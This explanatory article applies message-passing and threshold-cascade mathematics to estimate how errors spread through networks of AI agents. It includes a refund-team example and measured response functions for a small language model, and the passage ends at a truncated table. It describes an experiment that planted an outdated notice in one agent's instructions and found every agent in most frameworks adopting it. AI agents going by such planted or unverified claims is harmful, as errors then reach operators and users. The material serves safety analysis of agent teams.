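# Estimating the risk of very large failure cascades in networks of AI agents by message passing

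## How failures spread between AI agents, and why the average size is not enough

In a failure cascade, one part of a system fails, the parts that depend on it fail in turn, and so on until the failures stop spreading. Researchers have long studied such cascades in epidemics, finance and the spread of news. Systems of several AI agents can fail in the same way, because agents pass work and claims to one another and may build on each other's errors. An error may stop after one step or reach nearly every agent. The probability of such a large cascade is hard to estimate. The main mathematical tool for estimating it is message passing, a family of algorithms in which each member of a network computes a few quantities from those of its neighbours and sends them on, until the results describe the whole network.

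An AI agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Their earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), gives an everyday example of agents that depend on one another. A personnel agent processes a new hire, an IT agent provides the accounts, and a finance agent sets up the pay. The group can fail even though each agent may pass every test alone, because some failures arise only in what the agents hand to one another.

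Real teams are much larger than three agents. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the result of a search for new enzyme systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. People wrote one research brief, and agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. At the end they filed 19 reports for people to read. Until then, only other agents could have caught a mistake that passed from session to session. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

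### One wrong claim in a small team

Suppose a company uses five AI agents to write a program that pays refunds to its customers. A planner splits the job among three workers, a reviewer checks their work, and all five search the company's internal documents with the same tool. The documentation for Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a roughly similar product, in which named agents split a task, coordinate on a shared message board and have a verifier check their work.

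The first worker has to find out how the company stores payments. The search tool returns an outdated page, so the worker reports that the database stores amounts in dollars, when it actually stores them in cents. The planner copies the claim into its instructions for the other two workers. The second worker uses it to write the refund calculation, and the third uses it to write the tests. The reviewer runs the tests, which pass because the program and the tests both assume amounts are in dollars. It approves the work and reports back to the planner. All five agents now hold or pass on the error, though only the first worker saw the outdated page.

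The failure could also have stopped early if the planner had compared the claim with a few actual payments. The planner would then have dropped the claim, and only one agent would have been wrong.

An error of this kind can spread through messages between agents. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds shared memory and the document collections that agents search as other routes. It attributes the spread to agents treating their peers' output as a premise, and to their storing and reusing unverified claims.

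Giving an agent the role of reviewer does not guarantee that a team will stop an error that is already spreading. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent did, even in some teams with an explicit reviewer or quality-assurance role. The experiment probably overstates the danger of an ordinary error, because a claim in an agent's own instructions carries more authority than a message from another agent.

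### The team as a network

To calculate anything, we first have to represent the team as a network in which each agent is a node. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one reaches the other. Xie and colleagues draw an edge where one agent's output enters another's context, the text from which that agent generates its next answer. Edges can be one-way, but the first examples use two-way edges for simplicity. An agent's degree is the number of its neighbours. In the refund team, the planner exchanges messages with three workers and the reviewer, so its degree is four. The reviewer also has degree four, and each worker has degree two. Degrees can vary far more in larger networks. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, and the best-connected agent among them had 155 neighbours.

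The search tool is not a node, because it is not an agent. It sits outside the graph, and that will matter.

Each node is either working or failed. An agent has failed if it holds or passes on the error (mathematicians call such a node "active"). An agent may repeat a claim only to reject it, so repetition alone does not show that it has failed. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the agent's output implies it or if the agent's conclusion would not hold without it. By the second test, the worker that wrote the refund calculation has failed even if its code never mentions "dollars".

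A seed is an agent that fails at the start without influence from other agents. In the refund team, the seed was the first worker, which got its error from a document. The cascade size, *C*, is the number of agents, including seeds, that have failed when the spread stops. Many papers divide *C* by the number of agents, *N*, and report a fraction. In the refund team, *C* was 5, and it would have been 1 if the planner had checked.

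How far an error spreads can depend heavily on which agent it starts in. In two of the frameworks Xie and colleagues tested, a central agent assigns work to outer agents, which do not communicate with each other. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the error started in the central agent, but 9.7% in one and 15.9% in the other when it started in an outer agent.

However, an average of 9.7% could describe a system in which the error reaches about a tenth of the agents every time, or one in which it usually dies out but reaches every agent about one time in ten. An operator could accept the first system but might well refuse to run the second.

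The two systems differ in the distribution of the cascade size, which is the list of probabilities P(*C* = 0), P(*C* = 1) and so on up to P(*C* = *N*). The average is the sum of each size times its probability, so different distributions can have the same average. Suppose that in the refund team the first worker always starts with the wrong claim, the planner accepts it one time in ten, and the other agents then accept it too. The average size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 agents, although every run has a size of either 1 or 5. An operator needs the tail probability, which is the chance that the size reaches or exceeds some large value, and here P(*C* ≥ 5) is 10%.

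### Independence, and why a tree provides it

It is possible to list every way events could unfold among five agents, but not among a thousand, so any workable method for a network that large has to combine small calculations, one agent at a time. The accuracy of the result depends on whether each agent's neighbours fail independently of one another.

Two neighbours fail independently if learning that one has failed doesn't change the probability that the other has. The probability that both fail is then the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose two of the reviewer's workers are each wrong one time in ten. If they err independently, both are wrong one time in a hundred. If their only source of error is a premise they both copy from the planner, both are wrong one time in ten. Each worker's error rate is the same in both cases, but the joint failure, which is the kind that fools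 the reviewer, is ten times as likely when they share the premise.

A tree is a connected network without loops, where a loop is a closed path from an agent through others back to itself. Exactly one path joins any two agents in a tree. Removing an agent therefore splits the network into separate pieces, one for each of its neighbours, and nothing that happens in one piece can affect another. So as long as the agent has not failed, its neighbours are independent. Once it fails, it affects all of them, but it acts on each piece separately, so a calculation can treat the two cases one after the other. All this assumes that the seeds arise independently, because a tree rules out hidden influence only along the edges, and a common cause outside the network could still link failures in different pieces.

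The refund team's network contains loops, so it is not a tree. A tree with five nodes has four edges, and this network has seven. Without the reviewer, it would be a tree, with the planner connected to each of the three workers. The reviewer, added for safety, creates the loops. One runs from the planner to the first worker, then to the reviewer and directly back to the planner.

Large networks are often close enough to trees. A network is locally tree-like if short loops are rare, so that the surroundings of most agents look like a tree even though longer loops exist further out. Two neighbours of an agent may still influence each other through these longer loops, but influence is usually weak after many uncertain steps. Baumann and Starnini's predictions for their simulated agents assume that the network is locally tree-like, which is nearly true of the networks they use.

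### Two ways to protect eight nodes

The average is not always a good enough guide to action, because a step that lowers the expected damage may not lower the chance of a disaster. *Cascade Size Distributions* (Burkholz and Quackenbush, 2021) gives an example in a small network, where the threat is an epidemic and the protection is a vaccine. For AI agents, the equivalent of a vaccine could be a person who verifies everything a particular agent takes in and sends out, so that it can neither fail nor pass on an error.

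The network has eight nodes in two cliques, groups in which every node is connected to every other. One clique has three nodes and the other has five. A single edge connects node 1 in the small clique to node 2 in the large one. Failures follow the independent cascade model, in which each failed node gets one chance to make each neighbour fail, and each attempt is independent of the others. Each node is a seed, meaning it fails at the start, with probability 0.2. A failed node makes a given neighbour fail with probability 0.8 inside the small clique, 0.4 inside the large one and 0.2 across the edge between them.

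There is enough money to protect one node, and the obvious candidates are the two that join the groups. They look equally exposed. Adding up the probabilities on its edges gives 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 for node 1 and 4 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.8 for node 2. Burkholz and Quackenbush found that protecting node 2 gives the smallest average cascade, while protecting node 1 gives the smallest chance that at least 75% of the nodes fail, which here means six or more. The network is small enough to work out the figures exactly from these parameters:

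| | Average number of failed nodes | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.47 | 53.9% | 36.1% |
| Node 2 protected | 3.19 | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Node 1 protected | 3.42 | 44.4% | 17.7% |

Even in the first row, the average is a poor guide to the size of a cascade. A size of four, which is close to the average, has a probability of only 8.9%. The most likely outcome is that all eight nodes fail (22.2%), followed by exactly five failing (17.8%) and none failing (16.8%).

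The two protections give different results because of how the groups combine. Protecting either node cuts the link, so the groups fail independently and their probabilities multiply. Protecting node 2 leaves a group of three and a group of four. All of the three fail with probability 0.444 and at least three of the four with probability 0.418, so both happen with probability 0.186. Two failures among the three and all four in the other group add 0.008, so the probability of at least six failures is 19.4%. Protecting node 1 leaves a pair and the full group of five. Both of the pair fail with probability 0.296 and at least four of the five with probability 0.518, so both happen with probability 0.153. One failure in the pair and all five in the larger group add 0.024, for a total of 17.7%.

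Protecting node 1 leaves the large clique whole, and an average of 2.76 members fail in that clique alone, so the overall average stays higher. But six failures become less likely, because they require failures in both groups, and the small, strongly connected group now has one fewer member that can fail.

The gap of 1.7 percentage points is modest, and it depends on where the tail begins. If five failures count as a disaster, node 2 is a much better choice, because the untouched clique of five fails completely more than a third of the time. An operator therefore has to decide how large is too large before choosing which agent to protect, and needs the whole distribution to compare the options.

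For trees, Burkholz and Quackenbush give a message-passing algorithm that computes this distribution exactly, without simulation. Their model assumes that seeds arise independently and that a failed node never recovers. The refund team violates both assumptions. Its workers share a search tool, so one outdated page can mislead several of them even if they exchange no messages. The planner can recover by correcting the amounts to cents, then fail again if the reviewer's next report repeats the old claim. The reviewer also creates loops in the communication graph, so the graph is not a tree. It is an open question how much of the exact result for trees holds when agents share components, communicate in loops and revise their work.

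## The threshold model and the expected size of a cascade

The expected size of a cascade, which is the average share of agents that fail, is its easiest property to calculate. An average can hide the risk of a very large cascade, as the network of two cliques showed, but the methods for finding the full distribution build on the calculation of the average. This calculation also gives a simple test of whether a very small fault can spread through a large network. The calculation starts from a rule for how one agent responds to failures among its neighbours.

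### Two rules for passing on a failure

In a threshold model, an agent fails once enough others have failed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed the idea in 1978 for a crowd in which everyone can see everyone else. *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* (Como, Rossi and Fagnani, 2018) explains how to solve this case. If a share *x* of the crowd has joined a riot, everyone with a threshold of at most *x* joins next, and their proportion of the crowd is the new share. Repeating this step gives the share that has joined when the cascade stops.

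In a network, an agent sees only its neighbours. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies a version of the threshold model in which an agent fails permanently once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches its threshold. Each agent's threshold is drawn at random before the cascade starts. Watts used a fraction rather than a count because each neighbour has less influence on an agent that has many.

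The two-clique example used a different rule, the independent cascade model. In that model, a failed agent has one chance to make each neighbour fail, and it succeeds with some probability *p*, regardless of whether the neighbour's other neighbours have failed.

A response function puts both rules in the same form. Write *F*(*m*, *k*) for the probability that an agent with *k* neighbours fails when *m* of them have failed. Then:

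- in the threshold model, *F*(*m*, *k*) is the probability that the agent's threshold is at most *m*/*k*;
- in the independent cascade model, *F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, because the agent survives only if all *m* attempts fail.

Suppose one system follows the threshold rule with every threshold at 0.18, and another follows the independent cascade rule with *p* = 0.2. Under the threshold rule, an agent with one failed neighbour is certain to fail if it has four neighbours, since 1/4 is more than 0.18, and certain to survive if it has twenty. Under the independent cascade rule, it fails with probability 0.2 in both cases. If four of the twenty neighbours fail, the agent is certain to fail under the threshold rule, and fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, under the independent cascade rule.

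The two rules can also act together. *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks* (2010) analyses a model in which each edge transmits with a fixed probability and an agent counts only the failures transmitted to it. This becomes the threshold model if every edge transmits, and the independent cascade model if a single transmitted failure is always enough to make an agent fail. An AI agent that overlooks some of its messages and weighs up the rest would fall between the two. The response function of real agents has to be measured, but the calculations below work for any response function, provided that a failed agent never recovers.

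### Agents that one failed neighbour can tip

Watts asked when the failure of a single agent can set off a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a fixed share of the network however large the network is. Early on, few agents have failed and short loops are rare, so a working agent at the edge of the cascade almost always has exactly one failed neighbour. If that agent has *k* neighbours, it fails only if its threshold is at most 1/*k*. Watts calls agents that meet this condition vulnerable. If every threshold is 0.18, only agents with five or fewer neighbours are vulnerable.

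He then conjectured that a global cascade is possible only if the vulnerable agents form a connected cluster that takes up a fixed share of the network. This replaces a question about how a cascade unfolds over time with one about a fixed network, which can be answered with percolation theory, the mathematics of connected clusters in random networks.

In the simplest random network, every pair of agents has the same chance of being neighbours. For a threshold of 0.18, Watts's condition for global cascades holds in this network when the mean degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, the network consists of small fragments, so a failure cannot spread far. Above it, most agents have too many neighbours for one failed neighbour to make them fail.

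Watts checked this on simulated networks of 10,000 agents, with one agent failing at the start. The range in which he saw global cascades differed slightly from the predicted one because the networks were finite. For the threshold of 0.18, he ran 1,000 simulations at each setting and compared the frequency of global cascades with their size.

The frequency of global cascades matched the size of the vulnerable cluster plus all agents directly next to it. A seed need not be vulnerable itself, because it fails without any influence from others, and one vulnerable neighbour in the cluster is enough to start the spread. But the average size of a global cascade matched the size of the whole connected part of the network, which at a mean degree of 5 is 99.3% of all agents. Watts found this surprising and tentatively suggested that once the vulnerable cluster has failed, the remaining agents each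 have several failed neighbours, so even those that resisted a single failure now fail.

An operator who tests a system by injecting one error at a time could easily be misled near the upper end of the range. Few agents there belong to the vulnerable cluster or are connected to it, so nearly every test ends harmlessly, but the rare exception still makes almost every agent fail.

Watts found that global cascades occur in a wider range of networks when thresholds vary around the same average, but in a narrower range when thresholds are equal and degrees vary widely, with a few agents having very many neighbours. He attributes the difference to which agents are vulnerable. An agent with a low threshold can be vulnerable even if it is well connected, and then it spreads a failure efficiently. An agent that is vulnerable only because it has few neighbours can pass the failure only to those few.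 Well-connected agents are still dangerous as seeds, because they are more likely to touch the vulnerable cluster. If that cluster takes up a share *S* of the network, a seed with *k* neighbours touches it with probability 1 − (1 − *S*)ᵏ. For *S* = 0.05, that is 10% for a seed with two neighbours and 64% for one with twenty.

### The expected size, one message at a time

Watts's argument covers the start of a cascade from a tiny seed. *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* (Gleeson and Cahalane, 2007) adapts a method from the physics of magnets to derive an equation for the expected final size, which also works for larger seeds. The steps below follow the clear derivation in *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (Gleeson and Porter, 2018).

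Suppose a large network is random apart from its degrees. A share *p*ₖ of the agents have *k* neighbours, the mean degree is *z*, and each agent is a seed with probability *ρ*. On a randomly chosen edge, one agent is the sender and the other is the receiver. The message passed along the edge is the probability *q* that the sender has failed, given that the receiver has not.

The sender tends to have more neighbours than a typical agent. An agent with ten neighbours sits at the end of ten edges, so a random edge is ten times as likely to lead to it as to an agent with one neighbour. The sender therefore has *k* neighbours with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*.

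One of those *k* neighbours is the receiver, which is still working. Each of the other *k* − 1 has failed with probability *q*, by the same definition applied one step further out. If the network is locally tree-like, they fail independently, so the number *m* of failures among them has a binomial distribution, and *B*(*m*; *k* − 1, *q*) is the probability of exactly *m* failures. If *m* of them have failed, the sender fails with probability *F*(*m*, *k*). The second argument is *k*, not *k* − 1, because the sender's neighbours include the receiver.

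Adding up all the possibilities, and allowing for the chance that the sender was a seed, gives

*q*(new) = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) Σₖ (*kp*ₖ/*z*) Σₘ *B*(*m*; *k* − 1, *q*) *F*(*m*, *k*).

To solve it, start with *q* = *ρ*, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in as the new *q*, and repeat until the value stops changing. The value can only rise from step to step, and it can't exceed 1, so it always settles. The expected share of failed agents follows from one last step, in which an ordinary agent listens to all *k* of its neighbours:

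expected share = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) Σₖ *p*ₖ Σₘ *B*(*m*; *k*, *q*) *F*(*m*, *k*).

The equation updates all agents at once, whereas AI agents usually work at their own pace. Gleeson and Cahalane showed that updating agents one at a time in random order leads to the same final share of failed agents, although it changes how the cascade unfolds.

The condition that the receiver has not failed can change the estimate greatly. An older approach, which Gleeson and Porter call naive mean-field theory, drops this condition and lets every agent respond to all *k* neighbours at every stage. Suppose a network consists of separate pairs, each agent fails if its partner fails, and 1% of agents are seeds. An agent ends up failed if either member of its pair was a seed, so the true share is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The naive equation for the share *x* is *x* = 0.01 + 0.99*x*. Its only solution is *x* = 1, meaning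 that every agent fails, because each agent's risk raises its partner's risk, which then raises its own again. When *q* leaves out the receiver, it equals 0.01 here, and the last step gives exactly 1.99%.

The same error appears in realistic networks. Gleeson and Porter simulated the threshold model on random networks of 100,000 nodes, with every threshold at 0.18 and one node in a thousand as a seed, and averaged 100 runs for each mean degree. The message-passing equation matched the simulations closely, but the naive one did not. Solving both equations for these settings at a mean degree of 0.5, where the network is fragmented, gives 39% of agents failing with the naive equation and 0.2% with message passing. At a mean degree of 7, the naive equation gives almost every agent failing, while message passing gives 0.4%.

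### When a small seed can grow

The equation also gives a quick test for global cascades. If agents never fail without a failed neighbour, then as the seed shrinks towards zero, *q* = 0 becomes a solution in which no agent fails. This solution is stable if a tiny positive *q* shrinks from one step to the next, in which case the failure dies out. If *q* grows instead, any seed that makes up a fixed share of the network, however small, leads to a global cascade.

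When *q* is tiny, two failures among the same agent's neighbours are so unlikely that we can ignore them. The probability of exactly one failure among *k* − 1 neighbours is about (*k* − 1)*q*, and the agent then fails with probability *F*(1, *k*). So each step multiplies *q* by a fixed number, and *q* grows if that number is greater than 1:

Σₖ (*k*/*z*) *p*ₖ (*k* − 1) *F*(1, *k*) > 1.

This is the cascade condition, and its left-hand side is the average number of further agents that one newly failed agent causes to fail. For the threshold model, *F*(1, *k*) is the probability that an agent with *k* neighbours is vulnerable, and the condition is the same one Watts found earlier using percolation.

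For the independent cascade model, *F*(1, *k*) is *p*, whatever the degree. In the simplest random network the condition becomes *zp* > 1. With *p* = 0.2, global cascades are possible at every mean degree above 5, and more connections make them easier. In the threshold model with a threshold of 0.18, they stop being possible above a mean degree of 5.76. Adding channels between agents can therefore make a large team safer under the threshold model, but it increases the risk under the independent cascade model. This is a good reason to measure how agents respond before choosing a model.

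The condition is easy to work out by hand if every agent has exactly three neighbours. Suppose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and a largest value *θ* above 1/3. A single failed neighbour then reaches an agent's threshold with probability 1/(3*θ*). A newly failed agent has two other neighbours to tip, so it tips 2/(3*θ*) of them on average. This exceeds 1 when *θ* is below 2/3. Including the neighbour that the failure came from would wrongly raise this limit to 1.

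The full equation shows what happens on either side of the limit when 1% of agents are seeds:

| Largest threshold *θ* | Agents tipped by one new failure | Expected share failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 25.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.11 | 100% |

In the first row, each seed tips one of its three neighbours on average. That neighbour tips 2/3 of an agent on average, which leads to another 4/9, and so on. The series 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … adds up to 4, so a seed share of 1% grows to nearly 4%.

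In the second row, a quarter of the agents fail even though the cascade condition does not hold, because the condition is about vanishingly small seeds. If each agent in a team of a thousand makes its own mistake one time in a hundred, the team starts with about ten seeds, and a condition that narrowly fails is weak evidence that the team is safe. Gleeson and Cahalane found that the limits of the range in which global cascades occur depend sensitively on the size of the seed. In the simulations with a threshold of 0.18, one seed per thousand nodes raised the upper limit from a mean degree of 5.76 to about 6.5.

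### Why large random networks behave like trees

The derivation assumed that an agent's neighbours fail independently, as they would on a tree. Como and colleagues proved that this assumption is justified for most large random networks with given degrees, and they bounded the error. Their main result is for networks with one-way edges, where an agent can observe another without being observed by it.

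Their proof has three steps. They first take a random tree that grows outwards from one agent, and show that an equation of the same type gives the exact probability that this agent has failed after *t* rounds. They then compare the tree with the real network, where an agent's state after *t* rounds can depend only on agents at most *t* steps away. The tree therefore gives the right probability if the network within *t* steps of the agent looks like the tree. Finally, they show that in nearly all networks of this kind, the share of failed agents is close to the average over all such networks.

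The second step gives the bound. In a network of *n* agents, the average share of failed agents after *t* rounds differs from the tree's answer by at most

*d*(max) × *k*(max)²ᵗ⁺³ / (2*nd*),

where *k*(max) is the largest number of agents that any agent observes, *d*(max) is the largest number that observe any one agent, and *d* is the average degree. For a fixed number of rounds, the bound falls towards zero as the network grows. It rises very fast with the number of rounds, however. If every agent observes three others and three others observe it, the bound for 100,000 agents is 1.1 percentage points after two rounds, 9.8 after three and 89 after four. For 1,000 agents it is already 12 points after one round and worthless after two.

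So the theorem explains why the tree approximation works in very large networks, but it guarantees almost nothing for a team of a thousand agents. In practice the equations are much more accurate than the bound guarantees. Como and colleagues simulated networks of 2,000 agents that each observed seven others, adopted a new state when at least three of the seven had it, and could switch back. The equation gave a critical starting share of about 25.6%. The new state died out in simulations that started at 24.6% and took over the whole network in those that started at 26.6%, both at about the predicted pace. When simulations started at the critical share, the new state died out in half of them and took over in the other half. The equations are probably least accurate near the edges of the range with global cascades. Watts found that cascades there take longest to finish, which gives long loops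 time to affect the result.

### The calculation for one given network

An operator usually has one particular network and knows who talks to whom. Message passing can use that knowledge. Instead of a single *q* for all edges, let *q*(*j*→*i*) be the probability that agent *j* has failed, given that its neighbour *i* has not. Every edge carries two such messages, one in each direction. To update its message to *i*, agent *j* takes the messages from all its other neighbours, works out the probability of each possible number *m* of failures among them, and applies its response function:

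*q*(*j*→*i*) = *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) Σₘ P(*m* of *j*'s other neighbours have failed) × *F*(*m*, *k*ⱼ),

where *k*ⱼ is the degree of agent *j*. Once the messages settle, each agent combines the messages from all its neighbours in the same way to get its own probability of failing. This is belief propagation for the threshold model. The sum of the agents' probabilities is the expected cascade size.

The refund team without its reviewer is a tree small enough to check by hand. The planner has three neighbours and each worker has one. Let each agent be a seed with probability 0.1, and let thresholds be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that *F*(*m*, *k*) = *m*/*k*. A worker always accepts a wrong claim from the planner, while the planner accepts a wrong claim from only one worker with probability 1/3.

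A worker's only neighbour is the planner, so its message to the planner is 0.1. The planner's message to the first worker counts only the second and third workers, which have an average of 0.2 failures between them, so the message is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2/3 = 0.16. The planner's own probability of failing counts all three workers and is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3/3 = 0.19. Each worker fails with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.244, so the expected size is 0.19 + 3 × 0.244 = 0.922 agents. The method is exact on a tree, so listing all the possible outcomes gives the same numbers. Using the planner's full 0.19 in place of 0.16 would raise each worker's risk to 0.271, because the calculation would include the worker's own failures among the causes of its failing.

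Gleeson and Porter say that solving the equations for a given network takes an extreme amount of computation unless the network is very small. The equations sum over every combination of failed and working neighbours, and an agent with *k* neighbours has 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations for each message. The best-connected agent that Baumann and Starnini simulated had 155 neighbours, which would mean about 10⁴⁶ combinations. But the response depends only on how many neighbours have failed, not on which ones, so the sum needs only the distribution of that number. This distribution can be computed by adding one neighbour at a time, which takes about 12,000 short steps for 154 neighbours.

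The cascade condition has a version for a given network too. When all messages are tiny, each one is a weighted sum of the messages that feed into it:

*q*(*j*→*i*) = *F*(1, *k*ⱼ) × the sum of *q*(*l*→*j*) over all neighbours *l* of *j* except *i*.

The non-backtracking matrix records which messages feed into which. It has a row and a column for each direction of each edge, and an entry of 1 wherever one directed edge leads on to another without turning straight back. Multiplying each row by the matching value of *F*(1, *k*ⱼ) gives a new matrix, whose largest eigenvalue is the factor by which small messages eventually grow at each step. Global cascades can occur only if this factor is greater than 1. Most entries are zero, so a computer can find the eigenvalue even for large networks.

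Gleeson and Porter compared the two conditions on several networks, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and *θ*. For each network they calculated the largest *θ* at which global cascades are possible, first from the degrees alone and then from the whole network:

| Network | Mean degree | Limit from degrees alone | Limit from whole network | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western US power grid | 2.67 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 4,941 |
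| Random, three neighbours each | 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100,000 |
| PGP (encryption users) | 4.55 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 10,680 |
| Gowalla (social network) | 9.67 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 197,000 |
| Caltech users of Facebook | 43.7 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 762 |
| Oklahoma users of Facebook | 102 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 17,420 |

The values in the column for degrees alone follow from a simple formula. When thresholds are evenly spread, *θ* is at least 1/2 and there are no isolated nodes, the cascade condition reduces to *θ* < 1 − 1/*z*, where *z* is the mean degree. For the power grid, 1 − 1/2.67 is 0.63. Because the condition depends only on *θ* and the mean degree, it does not account for whether well-connected nodes are attached to one another. In a real network, these nodes may form a dense core in which a failure can keep spreading, even though an average node passes on too few failures to sustain a cascade.

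The difference could affect a decision. If the largest threshold in the power grid were 0.7, a calculation using only the degrees would predict that small faults die out, but one using the whole network would predict that they can grow. Gleeson and Porter expect the whole-network calculation to be more accurate, because the non-backtracking matrix has given better predictions in percolation problems. But they did not simulate cascades on these networks to check, and they warn that message passing tends to be inaccurate for networks laid out in space, such as the power grid. This is because of loops, which the graphs of real agent teams also have. An eigenvalue above 1 may also come from one small dense region, and the cascade may then not spread far beyond it.

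### Agents that need several kinds of input

All the models so far treat an agent's neighbours as interchangeable, but in many teams they aren't. An agent that writes code may need a specification from one source and test data from another, and a second copy of the specification can't replace the data. Kluge and Kuehn (2026) analyse this situation in *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure*, with supply chains between firms in mind. In their model, edges are one-way and come in several types, and a node fails if it loses all its inputs of any one type.

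Message passing still works, with a separate *q* for each type of edge. The cascade condition again requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix to exceed 1, but now the matrix has one row for each type. If all types are alike and the numbers of inputs and outputs are independent, the condition shrinks to

*L* × P(exactly one input of a given type) > 1,

where *L* is the number of types. A node with a single supplier of something it needs is the equivalent of Watts's vulnerable agent. A node with two suppliers of everything can't fail from a single fault, so it blocks a cascade while the cascade is small. Suppose the number of inputs of each type follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for random networks. The probability of having exactly one is then at most 37%, so global cascades from tiny seeds need at least three types. With three, they occur when the average number of inputs per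 type lies between 0.62 and 1.51.

In Watts's model with equal thresholds, the size of cascades grows gradually from zero as the network becomes connected. Kluge and Kuehn show that for some patterns of dependence between types, cascades instead appear suddenly and at a substantial size.

Kluge and Kuehn also found a case in which the equation for the expected size is misleading. They built networks of two groups, where failures could pass from the sturdier group to the more fragile one but not back. For some mean degrees, global cascades could start in either group, and those that began in the fragile group stayed there. In one such case, they started cascades from 500 different single seeds in a simulated network of a million nodes. About 25% of the seeds led to a cascade of intermediate size, and fewer than 1% led to one that reached both groups. The equation with a vanishingly small seed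 share gives only the larger size, because even a tiny share of a very large network puts seeds in both groups. They conclude that the size of a global cascade from a single seed has its own distribution, and that calculating it will require a new method.

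## How language-model agents respond to failed neighbours

The calculations so far take the response function *F*(*m*, *k*) as given, but for AI agents someone has to measure it. This is easier than with people, because an experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it gives each answer. Baumann and Starnini did this for agents that decide whether to share a social-media post, then checked whether the measured responses predict how far a post spreads among 1,000 agents. Other experiments track errors through small teams of agents working together. These teams are closer to real use, but it is harder to tell what each agent responds to.

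### One decision, asked 200 times

In this experiment, an agent "fails" when it shares the post. Each decision is a separate query to mistral:7b, a small open-weight language model. The prompt describes the agent as a social-media user who tries to maximise engagement, includes the post, and states that *m* of the *k* peers the agent follows support the post. The model must answer YES or NO to whether it will reshare the post. It receives no other information and has no memory of earlier decisions.

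Baumann and Starnini put each question to the model 200 times and took the fraction of YES answers as *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability of sharing at a single decision. The standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points. An agent with *k* neighbours can face *k* different counts, and each count requires separate queries, so measuring agents with up to 155 neighbours took about two million queries per post. A small team would require far fewer. In the refund team, the planner and the reviewer can each have one to four failed neighbours, and a worker can have one or two. If the three workers respond alike, that makes ten cases, or 2,000 queries for each wrong claim.

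Measured agents with more neighbours need a larger number of them to share, but a smaller fraction, before they become more likely than not to share themselves. With 20 neighbours, the required fraction is 28–34%, depending on the post, which is about six or seven neighbours. With 50 neighbours it is 18–29%, or roughly 9 to 15, and with 152 it is 8–12%, or 12 to 18. The measured agents with many neighbours are therefore easier to tip than they would be in Watts's model, where the fraction does not depend on degree.

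The response also depends on the content of the post, mostly for agents with few neighbours. If one of an agent's three neighbours has shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shares it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police, the probability is at most 0.23. An operator therefore can't safely measure an agent's response function on one claim and reuse it for every possible error.

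### From single decisions to a hidden threshold

The measured *f* is not yet the response function that message passing needs. It describes one decision, whereas *F* describes whether the agent has failed by the end, and an agent may get several chances. In these simulations an agent decides again each time another neighbour shares. An agent that ends up with *m* failed neighbours has decided once at each count from 1 to *m*, and it is still working only if it declined every time. The decisions are independent, so

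*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

An agent's effective response, as Baumann and Starnini call it, is the probability that it has shared by the time a given number of its neighbours have. If an agent with three neighbours has not yet shared, it decides again each time another neighbour shares, and it shares with probability 0.2 after the first, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. Its effective response is then 0.2 for one neighbour, 0.6 for two and 0.96 for three.

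An agent with a random threshold would behave in exactly the same way. Before the cascade starts, it draws a threshold of one failed neighbour with probability 0.2, two with probability 0.4 or three with probability 0.36, and with the remaining probability of 0.04 it never fails. It then fails as soon as its threshold is reached. The mathematics of threshold models therefore applies to a language model even though the model contains no threshold. For agents with many neighbours, *f* sometimes dips as *m* rises, but the effective response given by this conversion can never fall, because each new exposure only adds another chance to fail.

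Under this rule, an agent with a 5% chance of accepting a claim at each exposure has a 64% chance of accepting it within 20 exposures. The formula assumes that exposures are independent. An agent that remembers rejecting a claim may well reject it again, and the formula would then overstate the risk.

### Predicting cascades among 1,000 agents

Baumann and Starnini next simulated whole populations, querying the language model for every decision. They used random networks with a mean degree of 2 or 5, and networks with a mean degree of about 6 in which a few hubs have very many neighbours. For each network and post, they ran 100 cascades at each of up to 12 seed shares. They compared the results with the expected size from the Gleeson–Cahalane equation, using the effective response as *F*.

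The table gives the smallest share of seeds at which, according to the equation, the post reaches half of all agents:

| Post | Chance of sharing if 1 of 3 peers has | Mean degree 2 | Mean degree 5 | With hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
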